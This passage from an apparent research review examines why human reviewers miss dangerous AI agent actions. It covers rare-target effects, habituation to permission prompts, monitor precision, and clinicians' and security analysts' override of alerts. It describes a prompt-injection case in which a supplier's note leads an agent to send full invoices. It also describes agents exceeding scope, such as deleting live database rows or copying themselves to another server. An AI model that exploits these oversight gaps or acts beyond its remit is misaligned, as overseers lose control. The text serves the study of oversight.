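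Reviewers see only flags, so the prevalence they face is the monitor's precision. A precision of 0.9% is close to the 1% prevalence in Wolfe's experiment. If reviewers opened all 10,089 flags and missed true ones at the same rates as Wolfe's participants, they would miss about 27 of the 90 true flags, compared with about six if half their flags were true.

This also weakens the case for opening the flags at all, because *c* in the rule depends on *p*. If reviewers recognised only 27% of true flags instead of 80%, precision would have to exceed 1.1% for a $30 review to be worthwhile, and the monitor's precision would fall short of that.

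Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from everything else (their sensitivity), but it made them need much more evidence before they said a target was there (their decision criterion). A reviewer who rarely saw suspicious behaviour could still tell it from ordinary behaviour but would need more evidence to report it.

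Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that researchers published only the striking results. Fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had the data Caruso and colleagues needed. The average effect was large, though, and they expected most future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar result for airport screeners. They checked five sets of bags, the fourth of which contained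 many more weapons than the others. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, in which weapons were rare again.

In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested for the effect with malicious emails. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than at the higher rates. Each participant in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, so individual results are imprecise, but handling emails is more like reading an agent's transcript than searching for a knife in a picture is.

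Sawyer and Hancock saw a paradox, because a filter that removes most attacks also makes people worse at spotting the rest. Something similar could happen with AI agents. If developers made agents ten times safer, so that 1 action in 100,000 was bad, the same monitor would produce 9 true flags among about 10,009, and precision would fall from 0.9% to 0.09%. There would be far fewer bad actions, but reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them. Lowering the monitor's false-positive rate has the opposite effect, because it raises precision.

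Even if a monitor's overall precision is good, reviewers may miss kinds of bad action that remain very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a very large number of searches from a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a reviewer who often catches agents deleting the wrong files might overlook the first agent that tries to copy itself to another server.

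### Disagreement about the prevalence effect

Some researchers think people often see the rare targets they fail to report. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), 20 people looked for tools among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a target | Missed, without a correction key | Missed, with a correction key |
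|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Counting only their first answers, people with the correction key missed 27% of the rarest targets, much like people without it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had got used to pressing "absent" and did so before they could stop themselves, which is closer to a habit than to a failure of perception. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a smaller effect of rarity that remained after corrections.

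Participants spent an average of less than three seconds on each picture. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a transcript is unlikely to press the wrong button by reflex, but one who clears a summary every few seconds might. The mammogram results suggest that reflexive errors aren't the whole explanation, since medical readers usually work much more slowly than Fleck and Mitroff's participants did.

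Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who looked for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, once they accounted for the answers, rarity did little more to explain missed targets. They still believe that rarity has some direct effect, because the statistical margins were small and much earlier work points to one.

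It is also uncertain whether mind wandering caused people to miss targets. People in the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on displays with a target, but not clearly more on displays without one, although boredom should have affected both. Spotting a target may have made people more likely to say they had been paying attention.

The prediction for reviewers also depends on whether they get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Most reviewers don't, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much they would miss. Without feedback, people who sort cases into categories sometimes shift the other way, and start to count milder cases as bad when clearly bad ones become rare. Deciding whether an agent's behaviour was misconduct is partly this kind of sorting, so some reviewers may grow too strict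 as serious cases become rarer, and report harmless shortcuts as misbehaviour.

### Comparison with habituation

Both this view and habituation predict that reviewers will get worse if they see many similar flags and most are false. People usually have this situation in mind when they say reviewers will tune out, so a decline in that situation would not show which explanation was right. The two views make different predictions when flags are many but mostly true, or few but mostly false.

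| Flags | If habituation is the cause | If false alarms and rarity are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly false | Reviewers get worse | Reviewers get worse |
| Many, mostly true | Reviewers get worse | Reviewers stay attentive |
| Few, mostly false | Reviewers get worse slowly, if at all | Reviewers get worse once they learn that most are false |

The experiment with students' phones suggests that false alarms and rarity don't fully explain why people ignore warnings, since varying the warnings' appearance helped without making them more accurate. The study of air traffic controllers is weaker evidence against habituation, because it compared centres by how many of their alerts were false rather than by how many alerts each controller had already seen.

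A company with an unusually accurate monitor could test the second row of the table. If 90% of its flags were true and reviewers still became less likely to recognise true ones over several months, false alarms would be a poor explanation for the decline. The company would need to measure this on common kinds of misbehaviour, because reviewers might miss a very rare kind however accurate the monitor was overall.

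## Does repetition explain careless approval of AI agents' actions?

People who supervise AI agents may answer the same kind of request dozens of times a day. If repetition is the main reason they approve dangerous actions, they should catch most of these actions at first and miss more as they answer more requests. If they miss most of them from the start, repetition can explain only a small part of the misses, unless they were habituated before measurement began.

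Nearly all the evidence concerns permission prompts, not flags from AI monitors. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of the 15 commercial systems that pause for approval do so before every command or every call to an outside service. Their users therefore see much the same prompt whether a command is harmless or disastrous.

### One dangerous command per session

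Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them approve or refuse an agent's requests as they worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured.

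Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Habituation predicts a decline like this. The odds of catching the command fell by about three-quarters, from roughly 1:5 to roughly 1:19. In the experiment with students' phones, each warning that looked the same multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by 0.973, so 50 such warnings would also have cut the odds by about three-quarters (0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.25). The close match is probably partly luck, since Anthropic gives only approximate rates.

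But the decline explains only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If testers had kept catching 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and would still have missed the other 874.

The students, who knew which permissions to refuse, rejected 87% of risky apps at first. Nobody told the testers what to look out for, and they initially caught 17%. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but this 70-point starting gap is far larger than the decline in either study.

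The testers might already have been habituated before the study began. Those who regularly use coding agents could have answered thousands of similar prompts, and habituation carries over to similar stimuli. Anthropic does not report how much experience the testers had. If people who had never used a coding agent also missed most of the commands on their first day, earlier habituation to such prompts could not be the reason.

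The decline also has other possible causes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If every tester saw it after half an hour, for example, those who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fast approvers, and they would catch it less often even if nobody's attention had changed. Testers could also have learned from 50 harmless requests to expect another harmless one. The view that people miss alerts because real threats are rare therefore predicts the decline too, and unlike habituation within the session, it also helps to explain why testers did badly early on.

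The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving something dangerous. That may have made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing about the evaluation may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team users. That is a reason to want more detail about the method, especially where in each session the command appeared.

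The classifier's success makes it unlikely that the danger was usually too hidden to spot, though the classifier may have had information that the testers lacked, such as whether a code repository was public. Testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they weren't making up for its weaknesses.

The classifier does less well with actions that merely go further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests earlier in the year, the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. People had therefore noticed many of them. More recently, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding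 sessions. Improvements to the classifier cut the share of these attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March 2026.

These figures do not prove that users approve actions carelessly, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that users became less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

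The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they haven't stopped paying attention to the agent altogether. Plans come up less often than commands, describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and are obviously important because the wrong one may waste an hour. Any of these differences could explain why people reject them. However, some of the 39% reflects taste rather than concern about safety, since a user who wants a different layout for a web page will reject a safe plan.

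Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Habituation doesn't explain these deliberate choices. A user who turns the prompts off has noticed them and judged that they aren't worth the interruption, much as Herley thought people reasonably judged certificate warnings.

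Manual approval seems to let serious harm through. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, including only those from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show why people approved the harmful actions.

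### Prompts that leave out the danger

A person can miss a dangerous action on the first approval prompt if the prompt doesn't show why the action is dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

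*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used this example and others like it to test how much the contents of a prompt matter. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
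|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions. They made just 12 decisions after two practice ones, so repetition within the study can hardly explain this. Adding the exact details, the user's limits and the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 points, which means that missing information caused much of the failure. The further improvement in the last row is less certain. It was 7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening.

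With the short description, the volunteers still refused 45% of unsafe actions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%, although the dangerous commands they saw should have been easier to recognise. The testers also had code to write and saw only one dangerous command in a session, while the volunteers only reviewed requests, half of which were unsafe. Both differences would make the testers do worse, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, but their experiment didn't vary how common violations were.

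Uninformative prompts cause trouble in real use too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files, and judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. In 80, the agent's actions had gone ahead under automatic approval. (A few reports fell into both groups.)

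Repeated prompts may well have driven some of those 80 users to turn on automatic approval, and Zhong and colleagues think they did. But users who have already switched off the prompts can't overlook them, and they wouldn't see a redesigned warning. Public reports are also a poor guide to how common each failure is, because people are more likely to report a wiped hard drive than a small mistake.

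### Fewer prompts and more approvals

If people approve carelessly because they see too many prompts, those who see fewer should refuse more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports one comparison in which people who saw fewer prompts refused less, though the number of prompts may not have caused the difference.

Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the job. The third group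 first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, which were spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask about | User's rules chose what to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, as a share of those that people saw | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
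| Out-of-scope actions that went ahead, as a share of all | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The figures of 40.3% and 66.8% can't show that fewer prompts made people less careful, because the two groups didn't see the same set of requests. People in the third group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, so the figures for those actions exclude anyone who had chosen "never". These were presumably the people most likely to refuse. For example, ten of the 35 chose "never" for private information, so the 23 who later decided whether the agent could read private messages had already shown they were open to it.

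The bottom row avoids this problem by counting every out-of-scope action, including the 31 that "never" rules blocked and the 15 that "allow" rules let through. The third group still did worse. But its members had also spent time writing rules and thinking about categories before the day began, and Yan designed the experiment to compare whole systems, not single features. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't confirm this, and participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

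The first two groups offer a fairer test of whether the number of prompts matters, because Yan assigned people to them at random and everyone in them saw all seven out-of-scope actions. Those who answered 18 prompts approved slightly fewer of these actions than those who answered ten. With groups this small, the six-point difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that the extra prompts made people careless. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes are too few to test for habituation that builds up over weeks.

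Approving an out-of-scope action wasn't always careless, either. At least 84% of people in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind.

### Four hundred code reviewers

Programmers who review code from AI agents are closer to assigned reviewers, because the purpose of a review is to examine the work. Agents submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these requests in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These reviewers made 11,429 reviews over seven months.

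The reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last. Over the same span, the share they sent back for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

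Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, felt pressure to approve because of a growing backlog, or become habituated and started to approve by reflex. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They think someone who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

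That argument is weak because a comment usually points out a problem. If the code improved, reviewers would comment less and approve more, however closely they read it. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent could also sensibly spend less time checking its work.

A comparison with human programmers is more informative. Reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests in January 2025 and 41.7% by July. For requests that people had written for the same projects, approval fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% by June. The reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general, as they might have if reviewing had simply worn them out. These are monthly averages, though, and don't show how each reviewer treated the two kinds of code.

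Either habituation to agents' code in particular or improvements in that code could produce this pattern. The companies behind the main agents all updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by checking whether approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done or with the date, and found that it rose mainly with the number of reviews. But the effects are hard to tell apart, because each reviewer gained experience as the agents improved and half the reviewers did no more than 17 reviews. The requests didn't get shorter over the period, so a drop in length can't explain the rise in approval.

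The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show whether the later approvals were mistakes. Counting the faults later found in approved code would help. If reviewers let through more faults per request as they gained experience, they were probably becoming careless. A steady or falling rate would suggest that their trust was justified.

Even in the last tenth of reviews, reviewers approved fewer than half of the requests they looked at, compared with 97% for permission prompts, and mostly left comments on the rest. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time was probably spent waiting. The increase suggests a heavier workload or a lower priority for agents' code, but is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read it.

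### What people say about their own attention

Two studies from October 2026 asked people why they check less. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and nearly half said they read requests carefully.

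Interviewees gave several reasons for being less careful. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar, and also said there were too many to go through. Others blamed deadlines, or said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Some relaxed because the agent was working inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it could do little damage. Only familiarity sounds much like habituation, and even the person who described it may have made a reasonable judgement about requests that had always been harmless.

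In the survey, 76.6% of people also said they still looked more closely at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they did, they could leave prompts for routine actions unread with little risk. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that ought to have stood out, which suggests that people overestimate how well they vary their attention. The survey can't show whether they do, because people who miss a dangerous request don't usually know that they have missed it.

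*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI, who also gave mixed reasons for checking less. One said that after seeing the system do a good job, "I can offload this." Another knew that skipping checks was bad but called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. A third said that when very busy, they might skip checks without realising it. Approval fatigue therefore seems to include both choosing to check less and checking less without noticing.

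In the laboratory part of the study, participants improved with repetition. They completed three programming tasks, learned which of their solutions had contained mistakes, and then did three more. They fixed 27.8% of the agent's hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better aimed at what could go wrong. Practice may have contributed to the improvement along with feedback. Most users approving an agent's commands get no such feedback, because a bad approval often has no visible result.

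The effect of a visible failure may not last long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 out of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the view that people judge each case by what they have seen recently. Habituation explains the drop less well, since one correct result is hardly enough repetition to dull attention.

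### How experienced users supervise

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, puts the figure at over 40% by around 750 sessions. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that users grew careless, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The interruption rate rose from about 5% for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users.

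These users seem to have changed how they supervise rather than given up on it. They stopped approving each step and intervened when something looked wrong, which requires watching at least some of the time. However, some of the added interruptions may replace refusals, because a user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by answering "no", while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. The Decoder describes the increase as small, and 9% is still a low rate. Neither figure shows whether people interrupted at the right moments.

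Anthropic also points out, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code at the time asked for approval of every action by default. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from people changing the settings to suit them as they got to know the product. People who found the agent unreliable were also presumably less likely to reach 750 sessions, so experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

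### From prompts to flags

Repetition probably makes people somewhat worse at approving agents' actions, but most of their misses have other causes. In the largest experiment, people performed poorly early in the session, and Hossain's volunteers failed often within a dozen decisions. Short shifts or frequent staff changes might therefore prevent some of the decline in assigned reviewers' performance without doing much about the mistakes they make from the first case.

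The low starting point may not apply to people who review flags, though. Anthropic's testers were trying to do something else and had no reason to suspect any particular command, whereas a flag reviewer's job is to examine flags, and each flag is a reason for suspicion. Code reviewers are somewhere in between, because examining the code is their task, but an agent's pull request arrives whether or not anyone has found a problem with it.

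Claude Code sometimes shows prompts that are closer to flags. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These prompts follow repeated signs of trouble, so a sensible user ought to treat them differently from ordinary ones. Anthropic's figures for approved prompts don't separate the two kinds.

The second group in Yan's experiment comes closest to a test with flags, because a model chose which actions to ask them about. Seven of the ten requests they saw went beyond the agent's job, a precision of 70%, compared with 39% for the group that had to approve everything. Yet the second group refused slightly fewer of the out-of-scope actions, when it should have refused more if people responded mainly to precision. With only ten requests, participants had little chance to learn how often the model was right. The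 prompts also described each action in the same words for both groups and gave no reason for suspicion, so people in the second group may not have realised that the model had found anything wrong.

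## Do trained staff who work through alert queues behave like browser users?

Doctors, security analysts and public-health data reviewers understand their alerts far better than browser users do. They can check an alert against records, and they may have to answer for mistakes. If expertise, accountability and the means to check alerts were enough to keep people attentive, these staff should examine their alerts carefully.

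An alert usually interrupts a doctor who is trying to prescribe a drug or open a patient's record, much as a certificate warning interrupts a browser user. The findings on doctors therefore show how far training and accountability help people who are interrupted. Security analysts and data reviewers are closer to the people who review flags from AI monitors, because examining alerts is a large part of their job.

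### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital's electronic system, software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can usually override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Even the lowest rate is higher than the click-through rate for five of the six browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt measured.

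Many of the overrides were correct, though. In some of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed the patients' notes and compared the decisions with published guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
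| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide that it must partly reflect how the judges defined "appropriate". Two studies of intensive care from about the same time reported figures of 0% and 82%. Judges within a study mostly agreed, but judges at another hospital might not have agreed with them.

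A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it may still be right to dismiss it, but dismissing every alert this way can harm the few patients for whom the alert was correct. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that doctors in the United States dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014. By that estimate, about 5.5 million of the dismissals (one in ten) were inappropriate, and these led to roughly 196,600 cases of harm, or one for every 293 alerts dismissed.

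A better sign of inattention is a failure to tell serious alerts from minor ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. Doctors overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They may not have been reading the alerts, or they may have learned that the allergies in patients' records were often wrong. Overriding an alert also doesn't always mean ignoring it, because the most common reason doctors gave was that they had noted the problem and would take precautions.

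### Overload or desensitisation

Hospital researchers use "alert fatigue" for at least two different problems. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to separate them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. With cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, much of it useless. With desensitisation, they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, which is close to what this reference calls habituation.

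The researchers used records from 112 family-practice clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts overall, which left little room to detect a further fall, so most of the useful results concern reminders.

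If overload was the problem, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more useless alerts should accept alerts less often. Amount of work made no difference, whether the researchers counted patients or visits, but each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate. A clinician who averaged five reminders per visit would therefore accept them at about half the rate of one who averaged three (0.7² = 0.49). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen one for the same patient that year.

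To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders from the month the health centres introduced them. If desensitisation occurred, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, but patients were increasingly likely to have been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. The researchers reported no evidence of desensitisation.

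The result for repeats is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. They counted repeats as a sign of overload because a repeated reminder is unlikely to tell the clinician anything new. But habituation predicts the same result, because a repeat is also the same message shown again. Clinicians may also have been consistent, since a good reason for not vaccinating a patient in March is often still a good reason in June. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

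The test of desensitisation has a different weakness. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may never have given their full attention to a new one in a familiar format. If habituation carries over between similar alerts, acceptance of a new reminder would start low and stay low, and the results would look much as if no desensitisation had occurred. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that their clinicians' heavy exposure may have hidden an effect.

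Other hospital studies did find a decline. Ancker and colleagues describe one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* found that override rates rose over 18 months at a large hospital, and rose more among doctors who received more alerts, though we can't tell why from override rates alone.

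### Overriding as a habit

Baysari and colleagues (2017) argue in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* that doctors who get too many alerts come to override them out of habit, with little conscious intention. They object to judging alerts by override rates because that assumes doctors read each alert and decide it is irrelevant. Their evidence comes from interviews and from watching doctors at work. Baysari (2020) reports that on ward rounds, about half of all medication orders set off at least one alert, and doctors rarely read the alerts.

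Wang and colleagues looked for this habit in the records of a hospital campus in Singapore. In March 2017, the campus introduced an alert that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since catheters can cause infections. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds, and the average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

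The researchers gave each doctor a score for habit strength, *H*, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new *H* = old *H* + *α* × (*a* − old *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how fast the habit forms. With *α* at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise *H* from 0 to 0.65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and acting on the next alert lowers it to 0.59. When *H* was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the doctor would dismiss the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on *α*.

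This is weaker evidence for habit than it sounds, because *H* is a running average of what the doctor did before, so anyone who consistently thinks an alert is pointless will have a high score. Speed isn't conclusive either, since the text never changed and a doctor who had read it once didn't need to read it again.

However, the alert's design makes habit more plausible. A doctor could stop it from reappearing by ordering the catheter's removal or choosing a reason to keep it. If the doctor merely dismissed it, it came back whenever someone opened the patient's record. Doctors saw it about eight times for the same patient on average. Someone trying to save time would probably have given a reason once, whereas someone acting from habit would keep clicking "dismiss". (A doctor who wasn't responsible for the catheter might reasonably have left the decision to a colleague.)

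Clinicians responded differently to different alerts, which suggests they weren't simply dismissing everything out of habit. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most seriously ill patients and 69% for the least ill. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, alerts labelled as warnings stopped 54.2% of the prescriptions they flagged, while those labelled as reminders stopped only 1%. "Mandatory" alerts, the highest level, stopped 96.9%, but they presumably left doctors little choice.

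### Expertise and interruption

Greater expertise doesn't reliably make clinicians heed more alerts. In the emergency department, senior doctors overrode 56% of alerts and junior doctors overrode 64%. In the 18-month study, trainees' override rates also rose more than senior doctors' did. But Wang and colleagues found similar response times from interns to senior specialists. They also cite a study in which senior doctors read 17% of their alerts, while junior doctors read 78%.

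Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four and a half times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, perhaps because they have less training in pharmacology. Experts are better able to recognize a wrong alert, but their greater confidence can also lead them to dismiss a correct one.

The timing of an alert may matter more than the clinician's knowledge. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." Clinicians welcomed alerts that helped with what they were already doing, such as a message that all of a patient's blood tests were back.

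The hospital evidence therefore shows that professional duty doesn't stop people from dismissing alerts unread when they are busy with something else, but not whether they do the same when reviewing alerts is their main task.

### Alarms in security operations centres

In a security operations centre, detection tools raise alarms about suspicious activity on an organisation's computer network, and analysts decide which alarms were caused by real attacks. Of the jobs considered here, this is the most like reviewing flags from AI monitors.

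At one large security operations centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). That is one in 10,000, about a ninetieth of the precision of the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 833 hours to find each attack.

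Nobody can examine every alert under those conditions. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores. All three can lead them to miss an attack, but they are ways of rationing time, and an analyst who writes a rule to suppress an alert has noticed it.

The other 99.99% weren't necessarily errors by the detection tools. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 21 staff at seven centres described what they meant by a false positive. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of alarms were false positives but that "we still have to look at them". Most of these were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a tool may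 report every computer with an outdated version of Java, although the company knows about them and has decided to keep them.

An alarm is truly false when the tool misclassifies the evidence. One of the centres had a customer who sold a type of table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The centre couldn't switch the alarm off because it might be needed to detect a real attack.

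A more accurate detector would fix the furniture problem but not the Java one, because that requires the analyst or the tool to know about the company. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they used such knowledge constantly. One had learned to check customers' working hours after a lack of traffic on a Friday in Dubai looked suspicious.

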